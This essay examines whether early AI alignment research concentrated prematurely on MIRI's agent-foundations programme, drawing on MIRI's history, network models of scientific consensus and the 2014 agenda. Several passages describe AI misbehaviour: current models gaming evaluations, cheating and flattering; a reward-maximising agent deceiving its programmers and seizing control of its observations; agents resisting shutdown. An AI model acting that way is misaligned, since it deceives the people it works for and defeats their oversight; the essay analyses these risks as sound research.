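# Was early alignment research's focus on agent foundations a premature lock-in?

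## MIRI, agent foundations and the question about them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. For much of its history it researched AI alignment as a way to address those dangers. From 2013 its main programme was agent foundations, a mathematical study of how an agent would ideally reason and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. Few other organisations then had anyone working full-time on alignment. The field that grew up afterwards mostly studied machine-learning systems, which learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. MIRI now puts most of its effort into policy and public communication. The question is whether the young field settled on one approach too soon when it concentrated on theory.

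### Alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their designers or users intend. Developers can't give a system their intentions directly, so they give it something they can measure, such as a test score or users' approval, and training pushes the system towards whatever raises that measure. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) lists some of the results in current models: gaming of evaluations, cheating, obfuscation, overconfidence in wrong answers, and flattery. He also asks whose objectives count, since the interests of AI executives differ from those of American workers. The history of agent foundations is mostly about the more basic problem of getting a system to pursue any chosen goal reliably.

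Researchers have defined alignment differently. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They add that seeming to do so is not enough, and that the system's builders also need a formal understanding of why they can trust it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines the problem more modestly, as getting agents to behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Researchers can test any existing system against the 2018 definition, but nobody in 2014 had a smarter-than-human system to test, so theory was the natural place to begin under the earlier one.

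### What agent foundations studies

Standard theories of rational choice treat the agent as standing outside the world its choices affect. *Embedded Agency*, by the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019), uses the example of a video game to explain what this leaves out. The player, Alexei, sees the game only on the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. He only has to find the button presses that lead to the best result.

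Theorists understand agents like Alexei fairly well. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a formal model of an ideal learner, considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI itself.

Emmy, the other character in the example, lives in the world she is trying to improve. Her brain is part of that world and smaller than it, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. She can change herself, and would want some assurance that she will still have the same goals afterwards. She is made of parts, and one of them may start working towards a goal of its own. Even "choosing" is hard to define for her, because what she will do is a fact about the world that she may be able to work out in advance.

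Suppose that she has to take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain which one she will take, the other action has probability zero. The usual formula for what to expect from an action is

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action),

and for the note she is not going to take, that comes out as zero divided by zero.

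A program that decides by searching for proofs can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Consider the sentence "if the program takes the five it gets five, and if it takes the ten it gets nothing". If this sentence had a proof, the program would find it, given enough time, and take the five. The sentence would then be true, because the program would get five and, in logic, an "if" with a false condition always holds. The program can itself prove that if the sentence has a proof, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, any sentence that meets this condition has a proof. The program therefore finds the proof and takes the five.

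A person takes the ten without thinking. Theorists lacked a general account of why that is the right answer for an agent that can reason about its own workings, and agent foundations is the search for such accounts. Demski and Garrabrant use the program as a toy example to expose a gap in the theory; nobody found the fault in a working AI system. Much of the disagreement about the research is over how much such gaps matter for the safety of machines that people actually build.

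### A narrow sense and a broad one

In the narrow sense, agent foundations is the programme that Soares and Fallenstein set out for MIRI in December 2014. Its largest part, which they called highly reliable agent designs, deals with problems like Emmy's. On its page for *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI describes the aim as developing basic concepts and theory for engineering beneficial systems later, given how little anyone knew about how those systems would be designed.

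MIRI first published its agent foundations agenda under the title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". It renamed the agenda when it added a second one, on advanced machine-learning systems, and wanted to tell the two apart, according to a July 2016 note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) says that researchers would spend about half their time on each.

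In the broad sense, "agent foundations" covers any research towards a basic theory of agency, whether or not the researchers belong to MIRI or work from its list of problems. *Embedded Agency* stays close to the narrow sense. Demski and Garrabrant regroup most of the 2014 topics and add subsystem alignment, the problem of parts of an agent working against the whole.

Much confusion comes from mixing up the narrow and broad senses of "agent foundations". "MIRI gave up agent foundations" could be true of the 2014 list of problems but false of theory in general. If the 2014 programme failed, that would be evidence against its particular problems and assumptions, but much weaker evidence against mathematical approaches to agency in general. Likewise, a later success with quite different concepts would do little to show that the 2014 choices were right. The broad sense also gives a larger count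 of the people involved. Below, "agent foundations" without a qualifier has the narrow sense.

### MIRI's history in outline

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. The assumption was that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. After looking into this, Yudkowsky decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called "the Friendly AI problem", now known as alignment. MIRI gives this account in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, where its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, divides the history roughly as follows.

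| Years | MIRI's main effort |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI |
| From about 2003 | Alignment |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and with better reasoning |
| From 2013 | Agent foundations, and help for the young alignment field outside MIRI |
| 2017–2020 | A new, engineering-heavy set of alignment projects |
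| 2021–2022 | A search for better plans, with smaller-scale support for both research programmes |
| From 2023–2024 | Policy and communications |

MIRI's statements from the time document the break of 2013. When it changed its name that January, MIRI (2013) announced "a singular focus on research". It had just handed its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, and its work on rationality to a separate organisation, CFAR. A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. An outside chronology, Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, also dates the change to 2013.

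Other boundaries are less exact. Bourgon dates the engineering-heavy period from 2017, but MIRI had already promised in the summer of 2016 to spend half of its research time on the machine-learning agenda. The last change has two dates because MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and announced the change at the start of 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) calls public communication and policy change the "new top priority", and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes a "strategy pivot in 2024" and the staff's work for a global halt to frontier AI development.

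None of these changes ended the earlier work outright. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021–2022, though MIRI did not try to enlarge it. Duleba (2026), who managed MIRI's communications team before leaving the institute, writes in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI never stopped technical alignment research, but that it became a much smaller part of MIRI's work.

MIRI's December 2025 fundraising appeal (MIRI 2025) gives a shorter history, in which technical research was the main focus from 2000 until about 2022. This omits the years of community-building and makes the research look like one continuous programme. In Bourgon's more detailed outline, agent foundations was MIRI's main concern for about four years, from 2013 to 2016. Anyone who argues that MIRI held on to it for too long must account for how short that period was. MIRI's spending was also modest. According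 to the appeal, it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, with the peak in 2020, when its staff was largest.

### Three readings of the early focus

Premature consensus would mean that people agreed on agent foundations before they had tried the alternatives enough to compare them. It would become lock-in if they then kept to it despite contrary evidence because changing course had become too difficult or unthinkable. The early work was a justified focus if it was the best use of the people and knowledge available at the time, whatever its results. There was a healthy correction if people and money moved to other work because of evidence or argument, and early enough to matter.

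In the forum discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one of the first readers doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machine intelligence existed, and thought that safety and capability had to evolve together. Researchers who had settled on agent foundations prematurely would have dismissed this sort of objection. The comment also suggests that any consensus on the approach had public dissenters from early on.

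A reader of the 2024 update made a different complaint. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and said that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The reader compared this to late nineteenth-century physicists, who were so committed to absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether. The reader wanted more people working from different starting points, not less theory, and worried about the move towards policy and established agendas. If the reader is right, the alignment field may have settled too early on a set of concepts while putting too few people on the theory of agency in the broad sense.

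The case that the focus on agent foundations was justified relies on what researchers knew in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein argued that most of the work of aligning smarter-than-human systems could not begin without working designs for such systems, but that researchers could make progress on some theoretical problems immediately. This argument weakens as researchers get capable learning systems to experiment on, unless those systems are too different from the eventual dangerous ones for the experiments to be informative.

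MIRI's stated attitude to its own past is some evidence for healthy correction. Bourgon writes that if an old MIRI belief or strategy turns out to be wrong, the institute should "just ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on". The 2003 reversal fits that description well. But such a principle is easier to state than to follow, so each later change needs to be checked for what prompted it and how long it took.

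The readings conflict only if they describe the same people in the same years. MIRI could have been right to concentrate on theory in 2013, too sure of it by 2015, and right again to look elsewhere in 2016. MIRI might also have stayed with its programme too long while the researchers and funders around it never adopted it, in which case only MIRI was locked in.

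## How a research community can settle too early

Researchers can agree on the wrong approach without anyone cheating or reasoning badly. Often they can learn how good a method is only by using it, and they stop using methods that look unpromising. A few unlucky results can then end work on a good method before anyone finds out that it was good. Philosophers and economists have studied this problem with simple mathematical models, which help define what "too early" would mean for agent foundations, although they fit its history imperfectly.

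### A model with two methods

The philosopher Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), applied to science a model by the economists Bala and Goyal (1996), in *Learning from Neighbors*. Each researcher in it chooses between an old method and a new one. Everyone knows how often the old method works. The new one is either better or worse, and nobody knows which. Each researcher starts with some probability, drawn at random, that the new method is better. They then go through the same steps again and again:

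1. Each researcher uses the method that they currently think is better.
2. They see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
3. They revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence.

A simulation ends when everyone is practically certain that the new method is better, or when everyone is using the old one. In the second case the group can never recover, because work with the old method produces no evidence that could give anyone a reason to return to the new one.

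Suppose that the old method succeeds half the time, and that the new one succeeds 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. A researcher will use the new method if she gives it more than an even chance of being better. She tries it ten times and gets three successes. To see how much this should change her mind, compare how probable the result is in each case:

(0.6³ × 0.4⁷) / (0.4³ × 0.6⁷) = (0.4 / 0.6)⁴ ≈ 0.20

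The result is about five times as likely if the new method is worse than if it is better. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds that it is better by 0.20. If she started with a probability of 0.7 (odds of 7 to 3), she ends with about 0.32 and goes back to the old method. Anyone else who sees only this result will do the same unless they started above about 0.84. Yet a method that really succeeds 60% of the time will give three or fewer successes in about one in eighteen sets of ten trials.

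In a different example from Zollman, sharing results leads researchers to abandon the better treatment. Four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but each of them gets a mildly discouraging result, one with a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four see both results, and their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so nobody tries the treatment again. The chance of two such results was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56. She would have tried the treatment again, and that trial might have corrected the mistake.

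### Why more communication can hurt

Zollman ran the model 10,000 times for each of several patterns of communication. In a "cycle", the researchers form a ring and each sees only the results of the two beside them. In a "complete" network, everyone sees everyone's results. A "wheel" is a ring plus one member whose results all the others can see. At every group size he tried, groups in a cycle found the better method most often and groups in a complete network least often. He then tested every possible network of three to six people, and groups with fewer connections also tended to be more reliable there.

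In a sparse network, unlucky results reach only some researchers. Those researchers may give up the new method while others keep testing it. Good results also spread slowly, so sparse groups take much longer to agree. Zollman thinks the right balance between speed and reliability depends on the circumstances. That balance is hard to strike in alignment, where a wrong answer could be very harmful but researchers may not have long to find the right one.

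Bala and Goyal describe a more extreme case, in which an endless line of people choose between an old option and a new one. The new option is better, and everyone starts out somewhat in favour of it. If each person sees only their own results and those of their two neighbours, they are certain to settle on the new option. The outcome can change if everyone also watches the same five people, whom Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. If all five fail on their first attempt with the new option, everyone has five failures to weigh against at most three successes, their own and their neighbours'. With the success rates used above, anyone whose initial confidence in the new option was below about 0.69 switches to the old one. If everyone started below that level, the society never returns to the new option. The chance of five failures is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, however many people are in the line.

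In a small field, a few people whose work everyone reads could have a similar effect. But a group can also go wrong without famous members. In Zollman's simulations, the complete network, where everyone was equally prominent, did worse than the wheel.

The people in these models learn from one another's results but never treat a colleague's choice of method as evidence. Real researchers often do, which can spread an opinion without adding evidence for it. *Learning in Networks*, by Choi, Goyal and colleagues, tested something closer to this with human subjects. Each person saw a private clue, made a guess, and revised it after seeing their neighbours' guesses. Networks with a Royal Family were more likely to sustain an incorrect consensus than the two other kinds tested.

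### How far the result holds

The main reply to Zollman is *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017). They point out that he made the two methods almost equally good, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. They reran the model with many other values. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points once the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it had disappeared at 52.5%.

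Large groups also did well however they communicated. With Zollman's original success rates and 100 researchers, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sparse communication slows groups down and helps only when the problem is hard, which happens when there are few researchers, each round brings little data, or the methods are nearly equal.

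Alignment research in 2013 had few researchers and little data, so this objection has less force there than it would in a large experimental science. But nobody knows the success rates of different approaches to alignment, or therefore whether the field was in the range where the effect occurs. Rosenstock and colleagues are likewise cautious about real communities because it is hard to know which model and parameter values match which community.

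Experiments don't settle the matter either. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe one by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six built new technologies from earlier ones. Teams whose members all saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies, and less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. But Wu and O'Connor also cite work by Mason and Watts, which found that less connected groups were generally worse at solving problems.

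The dispute doesn't undermine the broader idea that a community usually needs a period of what philosophers call transient diversity, in which it keeps several approaches alive before settling on one. Rosenstock and colleagues accept that this holds in all the models they discuss, but they prefer to maintain diversity without hiding results. Researchers could be more stubborn or more willing to explore methods they doubt, or a field could demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review of experiments and several kinds of model, also finds that groups reach better solutions when they delay agreement or search more widely, though they take longer. The exceptions are mostly problems simple enough for trial and error, and teams whose members have conflicting incentives.

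Wu and O'Connor use the history of stomach ulcers as an example. In the early twentieth century, some researchers thought acid was the main cause and others suspected bacteria. A 1954 study by Palmer convinced the field that bacteria could not live in the stomach. The study was flawed, but the consensus lasted until Warren and Marshall's work in the 1980s. If fewer people had known of Palmer's study, some researchers might have kept looking for bacteria and found them sooner.

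Diversity also has drawbacks. Researchers working on a poor theory have less time for a better one, and Wu and O’Connor note that members who never give up their biases can prevent a group from ever agreeing. The community has to stop exploring at some point, but the models don't show when that point comes in any real field.

### When concentration is the right choice

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) offers a way to think about when a community should put nearly everyone on one approach. Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist working alone has a better chance with the photographs, so every chemist uses them, and nobody finds the structure. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group would have done better to put a few people on the less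 promising method.

The group wants to maximize the chance that somebody succeeds. In an illustrative example, ten researchers choose between two methods, A and B. If *n* people work on A, its chance of success is 0.4(1 − 0.7ⁿ). If *m* people work on B, its chance is 0.1(1 − 0.7ᵐ). With the same number of people, A is four times as likely to succeed as B, and each extra person on either method adds less than the one before. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the group's chances are as follows.

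| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one method succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.389 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.402 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.409 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.409 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.388 |

Putting eight people on A and two on B is narrowly the best split. The tenth person on A would raise its chance of success by only half a percentage point, while the first person on B would give B a 3% chance. But an even split is slightly worse than ignoring B altogether, so diversity for its own sake can waste as much effort as complete agreement. Even the best split gains only two percentage points.

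Smaller groups should concentrate more. With the same formulas, a group of six or fewer does best with everyone on A, while larger groups do best with at least one person on B. The founders of a new field might therefore be right to work on one approach together and then spread out as the field grows, even if they have learned nothing new about either approach.

Kitcher works out a general rule for a slightly simpler case, in which the two methods can't both succeed. If *N* people are available, the number who should work on the better method is

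n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Here p₁ and p₂ are each method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and *k* measures how quickly the methods respond to extra people. In the example p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.1 and *k* is about 0.36, so the rule puts about seven people on A and three on B. Splitting the group works better than putting everyone on one method when the group is large, when the methods respond quickly to extra people, or when they have similar chances of success.

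Kitcher also considers methods that make little progress until a critical mass of people is working on them. If a group has no more people than one such method needs to reach its full potential, everyone should work on the more promising method. Someone who believes that a new mathematical theory needs a critical mass could use this argument to defend concentrating a small field on it, but would still have to show that it was the most promising approach.

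Whether focusing on agent foundations was justified therefore depends on how many people there were, what else they could have done, and how promising each option reasonably looked. A justified focus can still fail, as in the example, where putting eight of ten people on A is the right decision even though A fails more often than not.

Kitcher shows that competition for a prize can bring a community close to the best split between methods without any planning, since ambitious researchers can avoid the crowd by choosing a neglected method. He assumes that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize. In the example of the ten researchers, though, everyone stays on A, because someone who shares A with nine others has a 3.9% chance of winning and someone alone on B has only 3%. The field would need someone willing to work on B for its own sake, or a funder willing to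 pay for it. Wu and O'Connor think coordination by funders is one of the more promising ways to keep researchers working on several approaches.

### Four tests for agent foundations

The models suggest four questions to ask about the history:

1. Did alignment research as a whole really concentrate on agent foundations?
2. Did researchers have rival approaches available, and did they drop them on thin evidence or out of deference?
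3. Did the focus continue after the evidence had turned against it?
4. Did evidence or argument bring it to an end?

Whether research was too concentrated depends on the whole field, not just MIRI, because in Zollman's model a group permanently loses a good method only when nobody is using it. As long as one person carries on, new results can still change other people's minds. It also helps to separate what people work on from what they believe, as Kitcher does, because someone might work on agent foundations because few others do, while thinking that another approach is more likely to succeed.

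Premature lock-in also requires that researchers had something else to try. They could not have dropped experiments on highly capable learning systems too early if those systems did not yet exist. If there was an alternative, it matters why researchers passed it over. They may have examined it and found a serious flaw, or they may have taken the word of someone they admired. The pattern of work would look the same in both cases, so we can only distinguish them using what people wrote or said at the time.

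Lock-in is harder to show than premature consensus. The researchers in Zollman's model switch methods as soon as they think the other one is more likely to be better, and they get stuck only because they stop getting evidence. To show that MIRI or the field was locked into agent foundations, one would need to identify contrary evidence, date it, and find out why people carried on afterwards.

Persistence alone doesn't show that a field has settled too early, because a few stubborn people can be useful. Kitcher's example is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that it was impossible. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having him. The same reasoning applies to a small team that keeps working on an unpopular theory, but not to a field that keeps most of its people on a failing one.

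The way the focus ended matters because researchers can leave an approach for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Funding may run out, or another kind of work may become fashionable or better paid. The move may still turn out well, but only by luck. Calling it a healthy correction requires finding the result or argument that changed people's minds.

### Where the model fits badly

In the model, every trial is plainly a success or a failure, but theoretical research is rarely that clear. Researchers can agree that a proof about idealised agents is correct and still disagree about whether it brings anyone closer to aligning a real system. They then have no agreed figure, like the 0.20 in the worked example, with which to update their beliefs. Years without useful results may mean that an approach is hopeless, or just that the problem is hard. This makes it difficult to date the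 point at which the evidence turned against agent foundations, or to say that it ever did.

The model also starts with people whose opinions are random and follows them as they come to agree, whereas the founders of a research institute usually choose a problem and hire people who already think it matters. From outside, the agreement at the institute looks the same as if a few early opinions had spread through the group, but its members may have each reached that view for their own reasons before they arrived. To show that the view spread by influence, one would need to find people who changed their minds and learn why.

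Another assumption is that each method has a fixed success rate. In alignment, experiments became more valuable as learning systems improved, so the later move to experiments does not show that starting with theory was a mistake.

The mistake could also have come later, when people left agent foundations. In Zollman's model, the group always ends up using the old, well-understood method if it is better, so its only possible error is to give up too soon on the new one. In 2013 no approach to alignment was well understood in this sense. But once researchers could train and test learning systems, that work gave them frequent results, while agent foundations gave few and its value stayed uncertain. Agent foundations was then in the position of the new method, which a group can abandon after a run of unlucky results.

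The same four questions therefore apply to the move away from agent foundations. If that move rested on a few disappointing years, or on the judgement of a few influential people, it too may have been premature. It would at least be easier to reverse if some people had kept working on the theory.

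## The 2014 agenda and the argument for starting with theory

In early 2013, well over a year before Soares and Fallenstein published the agenda, MIRI decided to concentrate on mathematics. In *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, MIRI (2013) reported spending dozens of hours on planning and consulting more than 20 outside advisers. It chose mathematics largely by ruling out other work. It doubted that more public outreach would achieve much, and groups at Oxford and Cambridge were taking that on with a prestige MIRI could not match. More introductory papers also seemed unnecessary, partly because the philosopher Nick Bostrom was about to publish a book on machine superintelligence. That left strategy research, such as forecasting how AI would develop, and research on "Friendly AI", MIRI's term for a self-improving AI with humane values.

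MIRI divided the open questions about Friendly AI into philosophy problems, which nobody could yet state precisely, and mathematical problems, which people could. It gave priority to the mathematics because few people could do good work on strategy or philosophy, so funding produced little of it. MIRI also thought that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory, and that a mathematician might take up a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of an early result within hours of MIRI posting it.

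Most of these reasons concern cost, staff and reception. They explain why MIRI could make progress on the mathematics, but they don't show that the mathematics mattered most for safety. The comparison also left out research on machine-learning systems. That approach seems not to have been among the options; MIRI did not try it and then drop it on thin evidence.

The planning may have confirmed a preference MIRI already had. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, told supporters in *Greetings from The Executive Director* (2013) that the move to research had been MIRI's goal "for roughly a decade". Still, MIRI began cheaply, with a four-person workshop in November 2012 that produced a new probabilistic logic. It expected later workshops to cost about $5,000 each, and wanted to learn from them how to produce this kind of research before it hired many people.

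A year later, in its plan for the rest of 2014, MIRI (2014) declared the new focus "tested and validated" and decided to expand. It cited progress on many fronts and reports that AI researchers were asking what they could work on. This was evidence that MIRI could produce results and might find readers for them, but not that the results would make AI safer.

MIRI had also learned that newcomers found it hard to contribute at its workshops, although it had chosen mathematics partly because outsiders could pick it up quickly. The people who contributed most had been influenced by Yudkowsky's essays, so MIRI planned to publish the essays as a book. That was a sensible way to find recruits, but it meant many would arrive with the same assumptions.

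### What the agenda asked

Soares and Fallenstein divided the problem into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues its goals, making it cooperate when people correct their mistakes, and giving it good goals. They derived six topics from these challenges, and the first four make up highly reliable agent design.

- Realistic world-models: how should an agent learn about a world that contains it, and find the things its goals refer to, such as diamonds, in a model that may describe only particles?
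- Decision theory: how should an agent work out what would happen if it did something that it will not in fact do, especially when other agents are copying or predicting it?
- Logical uncertainty: how should an agent assign probabilities when it knows all the relevant rules but has not had time to work out their consequences, as with a complicated machine whose every part it can see?
- Vingean reflection: how can an agent justifiably trust a successor that is smarter than itself?
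- Error tolerance: how can designers make an agent that accepts correction or shutdown, without giving it a reason to prevent the shutdown or to bring it about?
- Value specification: how can a system learn what people value from examples, and notice when the examples leave something important open?

Soares and Fallenstein divided these topics into fourteen technical problems, eight of them in highly reliable agent design. They gave agent design the most space because it had the most questions researchers could work on immediately. Yudkowsky had a further reason to emphasize it. In October 2013 he estimated that specifying how an AI should arrive at its values would be about 10% of the work, and that the other 90% would be building the rest of the system so that those values kept working as the AI improved itself.

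He gave this estimate at a meeting that MIRI dates to 27 October 2013, before the agenda was published. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser debated much of the case for the agenda there with three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published the transcript the following January.

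### Trusting a smarter successor

The successor problem is an example of the work the agenda called for. Suppose an agent, A, acts only when it has proved, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T, that the action is safe. A is considering building a faster agent, B, which would follow the same policy and also use T. B would be useful because it would find proofs that A would never have time to find.

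A can't check B's actions one by one. If A could work out in advance everything that B would do, B would not be any smarter. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. So A needs a general argument:

1. B will take an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
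2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever B does will be safe.

A can establish the first step by reading B's program. It can't establish the second, even though it already relies on T for its own decisions, because it would have to prove that step within T, and Löb's theorem prevents this. The same theorem led the program in Demski and Garrabrant's example to take the five-dollar note.

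Here □S means "T proves S". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □S → S, then T proves S. Suppose S is the sentence "pressing the red button is safe", when pressing it would in fact be a disaster. To trust B, A must prove in T that if T proves the button safe, then it is safe, which is □S → S. But then T also proves S, so A and B could both find a proof that the red button is safe, and press it. If T proves only true sentences, it can't prove S, so A can't prove □S → S and can't complete its argument for trusting B.

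A might instead try to prove that B will never find a proof that the red button is safe. This fails too. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that there is a sentence T cannot prove would also prove that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

One way around the problem is to give A stronger axioms than B. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent using T₁ can complete the argument and trust a successor that uses T. Adding further assumptions of the same kind gives T₂, T₃ and so on. But each successor must use a weaker logic than the one before, so an agent that starts with T₁₀ can approve a line of only ten successors, and the last of them can't approve a successor like itself. This falls short of the aim, which was a line of agents that become more capable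 at every step.

This problem is called the "Löbian obstacle", and Soares and Fallenstein had only partial solutions to it. They accepted that practical agents would mostly reason with probabilities instead of proofs. But an agent about to rewrite itself might want something close to proof, as engineers do for autopilot software. Similar obstacles had also already appeared in early probabilistic logics.

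It is less clear that anyone needed to overcome the Löbian obstacle to build a safe system. At the meeting, Steinhardt supposed that MIRI cared about it because any solution to alignment would run into it. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky rejects this description. When Steinhardt asks why he does care about it, Yudkowsky begins by saying how crisp the problem is. Soares and Fallenstein later justified the agenda as a study of problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face. But at least one of its best-known problems may have been included as much because it was easy for mathematicians to work on as because advanced AI would face it.

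### The unknown design of future systems

Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting with theory because nobody knew what design a smarter-than-human system would have. They looked for problems that would arise under any design, whether such systems were ten years away or a hundred.

Nobody knew the design, but people had reasonable guesses. Muehlhauser said at the meeting that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Amodei discussed the possibility that Google would build a vision system about as good as a human's within 10 or 20 years, using statistical methods similar to neural networks. Researchers could have asked what would make such a system hard to align, although they had only weak examples to experiment on.

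In the MIRI transcript, Karnofsky drew the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. He agreed that people would have to solve the philosophical problems eventually, but expected better AI to give them better tools. He said the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI". Soares and Fallenstein replied to this sort of view in the agenda, arguing that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but that making no preparations was much riskier.

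That is a good reason to start early, though it does not favour their six topics over any others. It is also hard to know which problems every design will share when nobody knows what the designs will be.

### What unlimited computing power would leave unsolved

Another premise was that some problems would remain even if the task were much easier. If engineers with unlimited computing power still couldn't write a program that did what they wanted, then they didn't yet understand what they were trying to build. At the meeting, Yudkowsky compared people who hoped to proceed without this understanding to someone trying to build a theorem-prover without knowing how an ideal one would work.

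Soares and Fallenstein used the history of chess to make the point. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could really play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the previous one, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a machine follows every possible sequence of moves to its end and works backwards. No computer can complete this search, but it explains what practical chess programs are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal solution for general intelligence.

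The method had already produced a useful result by 2014. AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, tries to maximise a reward that depends on what it observes. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a very capable agent of this type would probably take control of its observations instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Punishing it for trying would only teach it to deceive its programmers until it could succeed. Researchers could reach this conclusion without building anything, and it applies to any sufficiently capable system that maximises such a reward, including one that learned its behaviour.

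But chess is an unusually favourable comparison. It has fixed rules and an exact definition of winning, and once Shannon had described the ideal, it was clear that he had described the right one. Nobody can check a theory of ideal agency so easily. Soares and Fallenstein also concede that application has often come before theory. They argue that theory should come first where mistakes could kill people. That may be true, but it does not show that the theory can be found first.

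### Why tests would not be enough

The agenda's most persuasive premise is that tests can't establish that a system smarter than its testers is safe. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from 2002, when Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. A more intelligent system could find shortcuts that its designers could not imagine and so could not test for.

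Yudkowsky made a more general version of the argument. He said that if he had drawn a thousand good items from a barrel, he would trust the next draw, provided it came from the same barrel. But a system that becomes far more capable, he argued, is no longer in the situation it was tested in. His example was an AI that wants people to smile. While it is weak, it can only do this by making them happy, and it passes 10,000 tests. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the world in smiley faces. Its goal hasn't changed, but its behavior in the tests didn't show what that goal was.

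Steinhardt, one of the sceptics at the meeting, replied that the world changes constantly, so a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Amodei also thought that many potentially dangerous systems might first make crippling mistakes about the world. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky answers by distinguishing beliefs from values. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and can notice them, but a system with the wrong values may make none, and so have no evidence that anything is wrong.

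This answers the objection about general competence but does not show that formal theory was the best remedy. Steinhardt agreed that a superintelligence would need far more assurance than a Mars rover, but thought its complexity was a reason to rely more on statistics and less on proof. Amodei suggested designs that would explain their plans to people or store less information between tasks. Yudkowsky doubted that such measures would hold against a system clever enough to get around them. He said that if the problem proved much easier than he expected, it would be because AI was easier to make transparent. Researchers could investigate how easy that was by studying learned systems.

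Theory alone could not provide the assurance either. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand both what problem a system should solve and why a particular system would solve it. They said the second part had to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems existed, so even complete success with the 2014 agenda would have left it undone.

### Choosing what to work on first

Soares and Fallenstein selected topics by four criteria. A topic had to allow immediate progress, be one that others were not already working on, focus on alignment more than on making AI more capable, and be unsafe to delegate to AI systems later.

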